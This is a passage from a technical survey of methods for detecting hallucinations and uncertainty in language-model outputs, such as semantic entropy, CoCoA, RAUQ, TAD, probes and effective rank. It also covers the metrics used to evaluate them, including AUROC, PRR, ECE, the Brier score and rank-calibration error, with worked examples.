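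Part of this failure may come from the grouping. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers whose embeddings (numerical representations of meaning) passed a similarity threshold, instead of testing for entailment. Two financial summaries that differ in one figure can easily end up in the same group. On the financial summaries, a score that used the same similarities without forming groups reached 0.750, compared with 0.492 for semantic entropy, so the samples probably did differ in informative ways.

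Token probabilities can reveal some, but far from all, of the errors that every sample repeats. Pawar and colleagues also computed an uncertainty score from the top-$k$ entropy and the variation in confidence across samples. Depending on the dataset, between 21% and 56% of the single-group hallucinations had lower uncertainty scores than the median question without a hallucination.

### CoCoA: probability times disagreement

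Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs through Minimum Bayes Risk*, combine sampling with the probability of the answer the user receives. Their score, CoCoA, starts from the idea of risk: the average loss from choosing an answer $y$ when the model might have given another answer $y'$. If every different string counts as a loss of 1, the risk is $1 - p(y \mid x)$, which is the usual sequence-probability score. If the loss is one minus the similarity of the two texts, the risk is the answer's average dissimilarity to the model's other answers. CoCoA multiplies an uncertainty $u$ based on token probabilities by this dissimilarity:

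$$U(y) = u(y) \times \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\bigl(1 - s(y, y_i)\bigr).$$

Here $y_1, \dots, y_M$ are the sampled answers and $s$ is a similarity between 0 and 1 from a separate model.

Suppose the user receives "The bridge opened in 1937", with a sequence probability of 0.235, so $u$ is 0.765. If its similarity is 1 to the three samples with the same year and 0.4 to the other two, the average dissimilarity is 0.24 and CoCoA is 0.18. The same sentence with 1936 had a sequence probability of 0.168 in the earlier example. It gives a different year from three of the five samples, so its CoCoA score is 0.30. Unlike semantic entropy, CoCoA can therefore rank two answers to the same question.

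The example assumes that the similarity model detects the different year. Vashurin and colleagues warn that general-purpose similarity measures can miss subtle errors in tasks that need precision. Because the score is a product, it is also zero whenever all the samples match the answer, however improbable the answer was.

The tests used base versions of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each. They measured the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR), which is the quality gain from discarding the most uncertain outputs first, as a share of the best possible gain. A PRR of 0 is equivalent to discarding outputs at random. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were typical.

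| Score | Question answering | Translation | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.409 | 0.399 | 0.328 |
| Dissimilarity alone | 0.437 | 0.421 | 0.024 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.356 | 0.343 | 0.033 |
| CoCoA | 0.451 | 0.519 | 0.378 |
| CoCoA Light | 0.449 | 0.502 | 0.358 |

For summaries, disagreement among samples is almost useless by itself, perhaps because good summaries of the same article can differ a great deal. It still improves the ranking when multiplied by the probability score. Adding the two worked less well. Averaging the disagreement over every pair of samples, which no longer focuses on the answer being tested, also worked less well.

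*Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that CoCoA may require too much computation where response time is critical. CoCoA Light instead uses a small neural network that takes the model's middle-layer hidden states and predicts the average dissimilarity. The developer has to sample many answers once to train the network, but needs no correctness labels. After that, each new question requires only one generated answer. The table shows that this loses little accuracy.

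### P(True): asking the model about its own answer

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Anthropic, 2022) describes a score called P(True). After the model answers a question, it receives a second prompt containing the question, the proposed answer and an instruction to judge whether the answer is true or false. The score is the probability the model gives to "True" as its next token. The wording of the original answer should affect this score less, because the model is choosing between true and false rather than among many possible phrasings.

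Several tokens can express that choice. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) describes an implementation that adds up the probabilities of common variants of "True" and "False", such as those in capitals or with a leading space.

The basic version of P(True) needs one short extra pass through the model, while more elaborate versions need much more computation. The Anthropic researchers found that self-evaluation improved when they first showed the model many of its own samples. Farquhar and colleagues followed this approach with a prompt that listed all the sampled answers and, where space allowed, up to 20 solved examples labelled true or false. P(True) still had an average AUROC of only 0.698, although it seemed to improve with model size.

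Recent results vary widely. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), P(True) had an AUROC of 0.920 for a DeepSeek model and 0.959 for Claude Sonnet on 99 trivia questions. DeepSeek got 90.9% of them right, so its AUROC depends on only nine wrong answers. DeepSeek's average P(True) was 0.776, well below its accuracy, so the score was underconfident even though it ranked the answers well.

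*Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.61 for P(True) on three models answering questions about tables. For Gemini, P(True) scored 0.507, while the confidence the model stated in words scored 0.812. This kind of self-assessment doesn't transfer from trivia to every other task. On RAGTruth, Agnimo and colleagues found it informative for only one of three models, Llama 2 13B, and for that model the number of tokens in the response did better.

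*Not One Belief* (2026) tested P(True) in dialogues, where it ranked correct answers well but barely changed when the user repeated the question or agreed with the answer. The score responded mainly when the user contradicted the model with a wrong alternative.

### RAUQ: attention to the previous token

Each layer of a language model contains several parallel attention heads. When the model writes a token, every head distributes a total weight of 1 over the earlier tokens. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, noticed that a few heads usually give a high weight to the token just before the new one, and that this weight tends to drop when the model writes something false.

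In one example, Llama 3.1 8B was asked what Henry VII is holding in a portrait. Its answer wrongly mentioned a falcon, and the attention weight from one head in layer 29 fell sharply at that word. Most heads showed no such pattern, and averaging over all the heads in a layer removed the difference between correct and incorrect answers. The difference was also close to zero for attention to tokens more than two positions back.

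Their score, RAUQ, therefore selects heads before it uses them. In each layer, it takes the head with the highest average weight on the preceding token over the whole output. It then computes a confidence $c_i$ for each token from the token's probability $p_i$, the selected head's weight $a_i$ on the preceding token, and the preceding token's confidence:

$$c_1 = p_1, \qquad c_i = \alpha\, p_i + (1-\alpha)\, a_i\, c_{i-1}.$$

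The constant $\alpha$ sets the weight of the token's own probability. For each of a set of middle layers, RAUQ averages $-\log c_i$ over the output, and the final score is the highest of these averages.

In "The bridge opened in 1937", with the same token probabilities as before, the confidence in the year is 0.46 when $\alpha = 0.2$ and the attention weight is 0.8 at every step. If the weight drops to 0.3 at the year, the confidence falls to 0.22, although the year's probability is the same. Because $c_{i-1}$ enters the formula, a low-confidence token also lowers the confidence in the tokens after it.

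These confidences are not probabilities of being correct. If every token had a probability of 1 and every attention weight were 0.8, $c_i$ would still settle at about 0.56. RAUQ can rank outputs, but its raw values need recalibration before they can serve as error rates.

The experiments covered four models of 7 to 10 billion parameters and 12 datasets of questions, translations and summaries. RAUQ had a mean PRR of 0.414, against 0.307 for sequence probability, the best of the 15 other scores. Most of the advantage came from summaries. On Llama 3.1 8B, RAUQ scored 0.375 for summarisation, against 0.129 for sequence probability, and 0.396 for question answering, against 0.347.

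RAUQ needs no correctness labels for each task, but its setting differed between tasks, with $\alpha = 0.2$ for question answering and translation and $\alpha = 0$ for summaries. With $\alpha = 0$, the formula ignores every token probability after the first, so a summary's score depends almost entirely on attention.

Attention Score, an older method, averages log attention weights over all heads and includes the prompt. In an ablation on Llama 3.1 8B, its mean PRR was 0.051. Dropping the prompt raised this to 0.163, selecting heads raised it to 0.198, and the full RAUQ formula reached 0.400, so the attention pattern alone doesn't explain RAUQ's result. Agnimo and colleagues, using older models and different tasks, found that Attention Score was among their seven best scores and RAUQ was not, so the ranking of attention-based methods depends heavily on the benchmark.

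### A trained correction for early errors

RAUQ uses a fixed formula to carry uncertainty from one generation step to the next. In *Unconditional Truthfulness* (EMNLP 2025), Vazhentsev, Fadeeva and colleagues instead learn the dependence between steps from data. Both methods address the problem in the *Middlemarch* example, where a wrong first name made the surname after it almost certain.

They set out the problem with a simplified model in which each token is either true or false and depends only on the token before it. Write $T_i$ for the event that token $i$ is true and $F_i$ for the event that it is false. By the law of total probability,

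$$P(T_i) = P(T_i \mid T_{i-1})\,P(T_{i-1}) + P(T_i \mid F_{i-1})\,\bigl(1 - P(T_{i-1})\bigr).$$

In this simplified picture, the language model provides only $P(T_i \mid T_{i-1})$, the probability assuming the text so far is true. Suppose "Charlotte" has a 0.30 chance of being right, and "Brontë" has a 0.98 chance if "Charlotte" is right and no chance otherwise. The overall chance that "Brontë" is right is then 0.98 × 0.30, or about 0.29, which is much lower than the model's conditional probability of 0.98.

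The missing term, $P(T_i \mid F_{i-1})$, has no simple formula in a real model, where each token depends on many others. The method, Trainable Attention-based Dependency (TAD), estimates the left-hand side directly with a regression. For each token, the inputs are

- the probabilities of that token and several preceding ones;
- the attention weights from the token to those preceding tokens, from all layers and heads;
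- the scores that TAD has already given to the preceding tokens.

The training target for every token is the quality of the whole answer, measured against a reference, so even the correct words in a wrong answer are treated as wrong.

Training takes two rounds because the scores for the preceding tokens do not exist at the start. In the first round, the regression uses only token probabilities. In the second, it also uses attention weights and the scores from the first round. TAD's final uncertainty is usually one minus the average token score. Linear regression worked slightly better than a small neural network.

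On 11 datasets with Llama 3.1 8B, TAD had a mean PRR of 0.545, compared with 0.336 for sequence probability and 0.510 for the next-best trained method. In these tests, the training and test examples came from the same datasets.

TAD improved greatly on sequence probability when trained on labels for the intended task, but this advantage nearly vanished on unfamiliar data. When Vazhentsev and colleagues trained TAD on several question-answering sets and tested it on another, its mean PRR was 0.434, against 0.419 for sequence probability. The other trained methods scored 0.316 at best. After training on questions and testing on summaries and translations, every trained method, including TAD, did significantly worse than sequence probability, the simplest untrained score.

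### Probes on hidden states

A probe is a small classifier that predicts from a model's hidden states whether an output is correct. It is trained on labelled examples and leaves the language model unchanged. Farquhar and colleagues used a simple probe as a baseline. They trained a logistic regression on the final hidden state, using questions for which they knew whether the model had answered correctly.

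More elaborate probes differ mainly in which hidden states they use. SAPLMA applies a small neural network to the model's internal activations, MIND combines the last token's hidden state with the average over the sequence, and Sheeps learns how much weight to give each token. In the comparison with TAD on Llama 3.1 8B, SAPLMA's mean PRR fell from 0.308 with matching training data to −0.022 on unseen question-answering sets, MIND's fell from 0.450 to 0.183, and Sheeps's fell from 0.510 to 0.312.

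The simple probe behaved similarly in the semantic-entropy experiments, where its AUROC averaged 0.687 with matching training data and fell when the training questions came from a different dataset. A probe can learn features that accompany errors in one dataset but have little to do with truth in others.

### Density scores

Density methods do not learn from examples of right and wrong answers. They fit a probability distribution to the hidden states of a reference set and treat anything far from it as uncertain. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance. If $h$ is the hidden state of the new output, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance matrix of the reference states, the distance is

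$$d(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)}.$$

The covariance matrix adjusts for how much the reference states vary in each direction. A deviation of 0.5 counts as a distance of 0.5 where the standard deviation is 1, but as 5 where it is 0.1.

Agnimo and colleagues found that density scores were a poor guide to hallucination. The Mahalanobis distance and a relative version of it were each among the five worst scores in 10 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model, and a third density score was among the five worst in 7. They plausibly suggest that this is because the model generates hallucinations in the same way as its other text, so the hidden states of a false answer need not look unusual.

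Density features can still be useful when labels are available. SATRMD computes density scores for each token at several layers and fits a linear regression to predict answer quality from them. In the TAD comparison, it had a mean PRR of 0.481 with matching training data, but only 0.316 on unseen question sets.

### Effective rank

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-Based Uncertainty*, return to repeated sampling but compare hidden states directly, without grouping the texts. They sample ten answers and take the hidden state of each answer's last token from the middle layer. These vectors become the columns of a matrix. Its singular values, $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$, measure how strongly the vectors extend in different directions. Dividing each by their sum gives shares $q_i$, and the effective rank is the exponential of their entropy:

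$$\text{ER} = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_i q_i \log q_i\Bigr), \qquad q_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

The effective rank is 1 if all the vectors point the same way, and it equals the number of vectors if they have equal length and are all at right angles to each other. Suppose the five answers about the bridge had only two different hidden states, one for each year, of equal length and at right angles. The singular values would be proportional to $\sqrt{3}$ and $\sqrt{2}$, and the effective rank would be 1.99, or about two meanings. Real hidden states vary more gradually, so the effective rank need not be a whole number.

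On four sets of questions and three older open models, effective rank had average AUROCs of 0.764, 0.755 and 0.777. Semantic entropy had 0.759, 0.750 and 0.774, so the gain was negligible. Effective rank is more practical, though, because it needs no entailment model. It took 9.5 seconds per question, almost all of it spent generating the answers, compared with 11.7 seconds for semantic entropy.

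Wang and colleagues also tried to avoid repeated sampling by measuring how hidden states changed from layer to layer within one answer, but the AUROC was only about 0.57. They argue that randomness in choosing tokens may hide the effect of missing knowledge in any single answer, although their mathematical argument relies on assumptions about how the model transforms its hidden states.

The samples must also be varied enough to compare. For Mistral 7B at a sampling temperature of 0.1, which makes the most likely tokens dominate, even the best version of effective rank averaged an AUROC of 0.677, compared with 0.703 for a score based on the model's self-assessment. At a temperature of 1, effective rank reached 0.777.

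### Computation, labels and access

Running time differs most between scores that need more answers and scores that reuse the first one. In timings on Llama 3.1 8B with five samples, Vazhentsev and colleagues found that semantic entropy added 430% to running time, TAD added 5%, and the probes added between 0.06% and 15%. RAUQ added less than 1% in the tests in its own paper.

| Score | Extra computation per output | Labelled examples | Access needed |
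|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Several more answers and entailment checks | None | Token probabilities, or text alone for the discrete version |
| CoCoA | Several more answers and a similarity model | None | Token probabilities |
| CoCoA Light | A small network | None, but training needs sampled answers | Token probabilities and hidden states |
| P(True) | One short pass, or several more answers in the extended version | None, or a few in the prompt | Probability of one token |
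| RAUQ | A short calculation | None | Token probabilities and attention weights |
| TAD | A linear regression for each token | Yes | Token probabilities and attention weights |
| Probes | A small classifier | Yes | Hidden states |
| Mahalanobis distance | A distance calculation | None, but it needs a reference set | Hidden states |
| Effective rank | Several more answers | None | Hidden states |

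## How accuracy, ranking and calibration are measured

Studies of white-box scores use at least eight measures of success, and the better of two detectors on one measure can be the worse on another. Suppose, for example, that a model writes ten outputs, six correct and four wrong. Detector A gives all ten a confidence of 0.6. Detector B gives each correct output 0.95 and each wrong one 0.90. In the formulas below, $s_i$ is the confidence of output $i$, $N$ is the number of outputs, and $y_i$ is 1 if the output is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

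### Accuracy at a threshold

At a threshold $\tau$, a detector's accuracy is the share of outputs it handles correctly, by flagging a wrong one or passing a correct one:

$$\text{Acc}(\tau) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\bigl[\,\mathbb{1}[s_i \ge \tau] = y_i\,\bigr].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. At $\tau = 0.5$, neither A nor B flags anything, so both are right about the six correct outputs, miss all four errors, and have an accuracy of 0.6. At $\tau = 0.92$, B flags exactly the four errors and its accuracy is 1, while no threshold gets A above 0.6. Poor accuracy at 0.5 may therefore be due more to the threshold than to the score.

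Accuracy also means little without knowing how accurate it would be to always guess the more common label. SHROOM was a shared task, a contest in which teams run their systems on the same data. Detectors had to decide whether a text contained information that a reference text did not support. *SemEval-2024 Task 6* (Mickus, Zosa and colleagues, 2024) reports an accuracy of 0.745 for the baseline system on one half of the contest, where always answering "not hallucination" would have scored 0.633.

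The gap can vanish when one label is rare. *Lowest Span Confidence* (2026) includes tests on Mu-SHROOM, a multilingual successor to SHROOM. Human annotators found hallucinations in 149 of one model's English responses and none in the other 5, so a detector that flagged every response would be 97% accurate.

### AUROC and the precision-recall curve

AUROC needs no threshold. It is the share of correct-wrong pairs in which the correct output has the higher confidence, with ties counting half. For $n_1$ correct outputs and $n_0$ wrong ones,

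$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_1 n_0}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}\ \sum_{j:\,y_j=0}\Bigl(\mathbb{1}[s_i > s_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}[s_i = s_j]\Bigr).$$

The ten outputs make 6 × 4 = 24 pairs. Detector A ties on every pair and has an AUROC of 0.5. Detector B ranks all 24 correctly and has an AUROC of 1, although its two values are only 0.05 apart.

Real detectors fall in between. Suppose detector C assigns a different confidence to each of ten outputs, six correct and four wrong. Three of the wrong outputs get the lowest confidences, but the fourth gets the highest and so ranks above all six correct outputs. C therefore orders 18 of the 24 correct-wrong pairs correctly, and its AUROC is 0.75.

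Random guessing has an expected AUROC of 0.5 however rare the errors are, but AUROC is still unreliable when either class is small. The English Mu-SHROOM data has only five clean responses. Each is in a fifth of the pairs that AUROC compares, so moving one from the bottom of the ranking to the top would raise AUROC by 0.2. *Lowest Span Confidence* reports AUROCs from 0.40 to 0.64 on this data, a spread only slightly larger than moving one response could produce.

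The area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPRC, puts more weight on the outputs a detector finds most suspicious. Take the outputs in order, starting with the most uncertain. At each point, precision is the share of outputs so far that are wrong, and recall is the share of all the wrong outputs found so far. A common way to compute the area is to average the precision at each wrong output:

$$\text{AUPRC} = \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{j:\,y_j=0}\text{Precision}(\text{rank of } j).$$

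Detector C ranks three of the four errors first, with a precision of 1 at each, and the fourth error last among the ten outputs, with a precision of 0.4. Its AUPRC is 0.85, compared with 1 for Detector B.

As Agnimo and colleagues point out, a constant score such as A's has an AUPRC equal to the share of outputs that are wrong. That share is 0.4 here, but it would be 0.97 on the English Mu-SHROOM responses, so AUPRCs from datasets with different error rates are not comparable. Some studies measure how well a score detects correct outputs instead of errors, which would give A an AUPRC of 0.6.

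### Pooled AUROC and AUROC within one output

A biography may contain dozens of claims, and a detector can score each one. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, distinguish two ways of pairing correct claims, or other units, with wrong ones to compute AUROC. Macro-AUROC pools the units from all outputs before pairing them, while micro-AUROC pairs only units from the same output.

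The terms "micro" and "macro" come from *CLUE* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024), a method that scores the separate concepts in an answer. "Pooled" and "within-output" are clearer names, because "micro" and "macro" are easily confused with their meanings in classification, where a micro average usually pools everything and a macro average gives each group equal weight.

Pooled and within-output AUROC can differ greatly. Suppose a model writes a biography of a famous physicist, with nine correct claims and one wrong one, and a biography of an obscure painter, with one correct claim and nine wrong ones. A detector gives every claim about the physicist a score of 0.9 and every claim about the painter 0.4. Pooling the claims gives 100 pairs of one correct and one wrong claim. The detector ranks 81 of them correctly, ties 18 and ranks 1 incorrectly, for a pooled AUROC of 0.90. Within each biography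 all the pairs are ties, so the within-output AUROC is 0.5. The scores show which biography is less reliable, but they don't help an editor find the one false claim about the physicist.

The within-output figure excludes any output whose units are all correct or all wrong, because such an output has no pairs of correct and wrong units to compare.

### PRR: what discarding outputs gains

PRR measures how much a system gains by declining to answer when it is uncertain. Malinin and Gales used it in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020) to test whether uncertainty scores could identify sentences that were hard for a model to translate or transcribe.

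The system discards outputs one at a time, the most uncertain first, and records the average quality of those that remain. Plotting that quality against the share discarded gives a curve, and the area under it is $\text{AUC}_U$. Discarding at random gives a flat line on average. An oracle, which knows the true quality of every output and discards the worst first, gives the best possible curve. In these terms,

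$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\text{AUC}_U - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{oracle}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}.$$

Detector B matches the oracle, so its PRR is 1. Detector A can only discard at random, so its expected PRR is 0. A negative PRR means the score tends to discard the better outputs.

PRRs from different papers are often not comparable because they cover different portions of the curve. Agnimo and colleagues use the whole curve. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025), which describes RAUQ, uses only the part up to 50% rejection, on the grounds that rejecting more would be impractical in most applications.

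Detector C shows how much PRR can depend on how much of the curve is averaged. Its three most uncertain outputs are all errors, and discarding them raises accuracy from 0.60 to 0.86. The next six outputs discarded are all correct, which leaves only a confident error. Averaging the accuracy at every step gives a PRR of 0.15 over the whole curve but 0.71 over the first half. Using only ten outputs exaggerates the effect, because the final steps depend on one or two of them, but a confident error always lowers the whole-curve PRR more than the first-half PRR.

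Some studies report the plain area under the accuracy curve (AUARC), without dividing by the oracle's gain. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) object in *Uncertainty in Language Models* that AUARC is high even for a useless score if the model is nearly always right. PRR is 0 for a useless score, whatever the model's accuracy.

When every output is either right or wrong, PRR adds little to AUROC. Amit and colleagues found the two almost perfectly correlated and kept only AUROC. Unlike AUROC, PRR also works with graded quality scores, so studies of translation and summarisation tend to use it.

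### Spearman's rho, and the first confusing use of "calibration"

AUROC requires a yes-or-no label. If quality comes as a grade, a study has to choose a cut-off, and Huang and colleagues found that moving the cut-off can change which score comes out best. Spearman's rho uses the grades directly. It replaces the scores and the grades by their ranks, with tied values sharing an average rank, and takes the ordinary correlation of the ranks:

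$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)(q_i - \bar q)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (q_i - \bar q)^2}}.$$

Here $r_i$ is the rank of output $i$ by score, $q_i$ is its rank by grade, and bars denote averages. Detector B's rho with the right-or-wrong labels is 1. Rho is undefined for Detector A because its constant score makes the denominator zero.

In SHROOM, five annotators judged whether each item contained a hallucination. Mickus and colleagues scored each system by Spearman's rho between its probabilities and the share of annotators who saw a hallucination, and called the result "calibration". Rho measures only whether the probabilities and shares rank the items in the same order, whereas calibration usually means that probabilities match observed rates. Suppose the shares for four items are 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1, and a system gives hallucination probabilities of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03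 and 0.04. Its rho is 1, but its average probability is 0.025 and the average share is 0.45, so anyone who took the probabilities at face value would release all four texts.

Five annotators can produce only six different shares, so many items are tied. A system that gives every item a different probability can't reach a rho of 1, even if it never ranks an item above one with a higher share.

Mu-SHROOM moved from whole texts to the exact passages that annotators had marked. *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) reports that the organisers again used rho for the graded labels. For yes-or-no labels, they used intersection-over-union, which is the number of characters that both the system and the annotators mark, divided by the number that either marks.

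The 2026 contest, on text about images, kept both measures. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) computes rho over the characters of each response and then averages over responses, so rho is a within-output measure. If the annotators marked nothing, rho is undefined, and the response gets full marks only if the system did not mark a single character. The correlation does not measure calibration, because dividing every probability by 100 would leave it unchanged. The overview nevertheless says it rewards "well-calibrated" confidence, and a paper from one of the teams, *Sckwoky at SHROOM-Visions* (2026), describes the team's improved correlation as better "confidence calibration".

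### ECE and the Brier score

Expected calibration error, or ECE, does compare stated confidence with observed frequency. It sorts the outputs into $m$ bins of similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of outputs:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{|B_j|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_j) - \text{conf}(B_j)\bigr|.$$

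All of detector A's outputs fall into one bin, where the confidence is 0.6 and so is the accuracy. Its ECE is 0. For detector B, take ten equal bins that include their upper limits, which is how Amit and colleagues define them. The wrong outputs at 0.90 then fall into the bin from 0.8 to 0.9 and the correct ones at 0.95 into the bin above, and

$$\text{ECE} = 0.6 \times |1 - 0.95| + 0.4 \times |0 - 0.90| = 0.39.$$

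The ECE depends on the bins. With only five, all ten of B's outputs would fall in the top bin, where the average confidence is 0.93 and the accuracy is 0.6. The ECE would be the difference, 0.33, because B's slight underconfidence about the correct outputs would offset some of its overconfidence about the wrong ones.

ECE also needs confidences between 0 and 1, but many white-box scores, including perplexity and semantic entropy, can be far above 1. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, distinguish two remedies. Normalisation maps the scores into that range, for example by rescaling or shifting them, but an output that then scores 0.8 need not have an 80% chance of being correct. Recalibration replaces each score with the quality observed in labelled outputs with similar scores.

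Recalibration can lower ECE but worsen ranking. The simplest kind sorts the labelled outputs into bins by confidence and gives every output in a bin that bin's accuracy as its new confidence. If all of B's outputs were in the top bin, each would get a confidence of 0.6, making B identical to A. B's ECE would fall to 0, but its AUROC would fall from 1 to 0.5. Mapping 0.95 to 1 and 0.90 to 0 instead would also bring ECE to 0 but keep the perfect ranking. In tests by Amit and colleagues, binned recalibration gave the lowest ECE but harmed ranking.

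The Brier score has no bins. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(s_i - y_i)^2.$$

A lower Brier score is better. Detector A scores 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Detector B scores 0.6 × 0.05² + 0.4 × 0.90² = 0.33, almost all of it from the four errors it rated at 0.90. B scores worse even though it separates right from wrong outputs perfectly and A doesn't separate them at all. The Brier score reflects both calibration and separation, so a poor score alone doesn't show which of them is at fault.

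### Rank-calibration error, and the second confusing use

Huang and colleagues wanted a measure that would accept scores on any scale and grades without a cut-off. Their rank-calibration error, or RCE, rests on the principle that expected quality should fall as uncertainty rises. Let $U$ be the uncertainty of a random output, $U'$ that of another, and $\text{reg}(u)$ the average quality of outputs with uncertainty $u$. Then

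$$\text{RCE} = \mathbb{E}_U\Bigl[\,\bigl|\,P_{U'}\bigl(\text{reg}(U') \ge \text{reg}(U)\bigr) - P_{U'}\bigl(U' \le U\bigr)\bigr|\,\Bigr].$$

In words, if an output is among the 10% least uncertain, its expected quality should be among the top 10%.

In practice, RCE is estimated by sorting the outputs by uncertainty and dividing them into bins of equal size. Suppose five bins, from least to most uncertain, have accuracies of 0.9, 0.7, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. The second and third are in the wrong order. Each is one place from its correct rank, out of a possible four, which is a difference of 0.25. The other three bins have a difference of 0, so the average over the five bins gives an RCE of 0.10.

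Despite its name, RCE does not test whether scores are calibrated probabilities. Huang and colleagues prove that an order-preserving mapping can turn a score with an RCE of 0 into calibrated probabilities, but the raw score may still be far from calibrated. B, for example, has an RCE of 0 and an ECE of 0.39. They also prove that RCE and ECE can take any pair of values above 0 and up to 0.5, so neither can be inferred from the other.

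A low RCE doesn't guarantee useful ranking either, because RCE depends on the order of the bins' accuracies and not on how far apart they are. If the five accuracies were 0.62, 0.61, 0.60, 0.59 and 0.58, RCE would be 0, but AUROC would be only 0.52 with outputs in the same bin treated as tied.

Ties can lower RCE without making a score more informative. Detector A gives every answer the same confidence, so nothing can be out of order and its RCE is also 0. If its confidences varied by tiny random amounts, so that no two were equal, they would be just as uninformative, but RCE would jump to 0.5. Binned recalibration creates ties. Huang and colleagues used it to lower the RCE of semantic entropy by 42% to 80% for GPT-3.5-turbo, but because of the ties, those reductions don't establish that the recalibrated score was better at picking out wrong answers.

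### The same outputs, different winners

| Measure | Detector A | Detector B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.60 | Tie |
| Accuracy at the best threshold | 0.60 | 1.00 | B |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 1.00 | B |
| AUPRC for errors | 0.40 | 1.00 | B |
| PRR | 0 | 1.00 | B |
| Spearman's rho | Undefined | 1.00 | B |
| ECE with ten bins | 0 | 0.39 | A |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.33 | A |
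| RCE | 0 | 0 | Tie |

In real results, too, the best score can depend on the metric. Ou and colleagues compared 16 scores on trivia questions answered by Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. BSDetector, which draws on repeated answers and the model's self-assessment, had the best AUROC, at 0.72. MARS, which weights token probabilities by their contribution to the meaning, had the best AUPRC. Ecc, which is based on the similarity of repeated answers, had the best ECE and Brier score, but its AUROC was 0.37, so it usually gave wrong answers higher confidence than correct ones. When a model gets most questions wrong, as this one did, a score can achieve a fairly low ECE just by having low values.

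Ecc's figures may be unreliable. On arithmetic problems in the same table, it has an ECE of 0.43 and a Brier score of 0.03. These cannot both be correct, because the Brier score cannot be lower than the square of the ECE, which is 0.18 here. The trivia figures are possible, but they may contain the same mistake.

### Which measure suits which use

A detector used for a review queue should be judged by how many errors the reviewer finds in the time available. AUROC is only a rough guide to this, because it gives equal weight to pairs of outputs that the reviewer will never reach. For example, a reviewer might have time to read 50 of 1,000 outputs, 100 of which are errors. One detector puts 50 of the errors at the top of the list and scatters the rest evenly among the correct outputs. Another scatters all 100 errors evenly among the more suspicious half of the correct outputs. Both have an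 AUROC of 0.75, but the reviewer finds 50 errors with the first and about 9 with the second. Precision among the first 50 outputs directly measures the reviewer's success, and AUPRC reflects it better than AUROC does. If the reviewer is checking claims inside one long document, the within-output AUROC is more relevant than the pooled one.

PRR is the natural choice for abstention, ideally computed over the range of rejection rates the system could tolerate. *ReDAct* (2026) uses it to choose scores for AI agents in which a small model hands uncertain decisions to a larger one. It computes PRR only up to 50% rejection, because rejecting more can make quality look artificially high. Ou and colleagues treat "coverage", meaning formal guarantees about abstention, as a separate objective and measure it by the area under the risk-coverage curve. In their results, that area and AUARC add up to almost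 exactly 1 for every score. The area therefore measures ranking just as AUARC does, except that lower is better, and it can't establish that a guarantee holds.

PRR does not provide a threshold for withholding answers, however. A hospital that wants 95% of its released answers to be correct can set the threshold using calibrated confidences. It can also choose the threshold directly on labelled answers of the same kind, in which case the raw score only has to rank answers well.

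A probability shown to a user has to be calibrated, so ECE and the Brier score are the relevant measures. A good ECE is not enough, because detector A has a perfect ECE but would show users "60%" beside every answer. Reporting AUROC as well would reveal that detector A's scores cannot separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

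## Mathematical reasons why calibrated scores can rank badly

Detector A, which gave every output the same confidence, was perfectly calibrated but no help in finding errors. Scores that vary between outputs can have a milder form of this problem, and algebra shows how severe it can get.

### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score reflects both calibration and separation, and it can be split into parts that measure each. Singh, Bay and colleagues (2021), in *On Deep Neural Network Calibration by Regularization and Its Impact on Refinement*, credit this result to Murphy, who published it in 1973. Write $c(s)$ for the share of correct outputs among those with confidence $s$, and $\pi$ for the share of correct outputs overall. Then

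$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(s-y)^2\bigr] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(s-c(s))^2\bigr]}_{\text{calibration error}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(c(s)-\pi)^2\bigr]}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\pi(1-\pi)}_{\text{base-rate variance}}.$$

The decomposition follows from writing $s-y$ as $(s-c(s)) + (c(s)-y)$, squaring, and averaging over outputs. The cross term vanishes because $c(s)-y$ averages to zero among outputs with the same confidence. This leaves the calibration error plus $\mathbb{E}[(c(s)-y)^2]$. Among outputs with confidence $s$, $(c(s)-y)^2$ averages to $c(s)(1-c(s))$, the variance of a yes-or-no label. Averaging this variance over all outputs gives $\pi(1-\pi)$ minus the resolution, which is the variance of $c(s)$.

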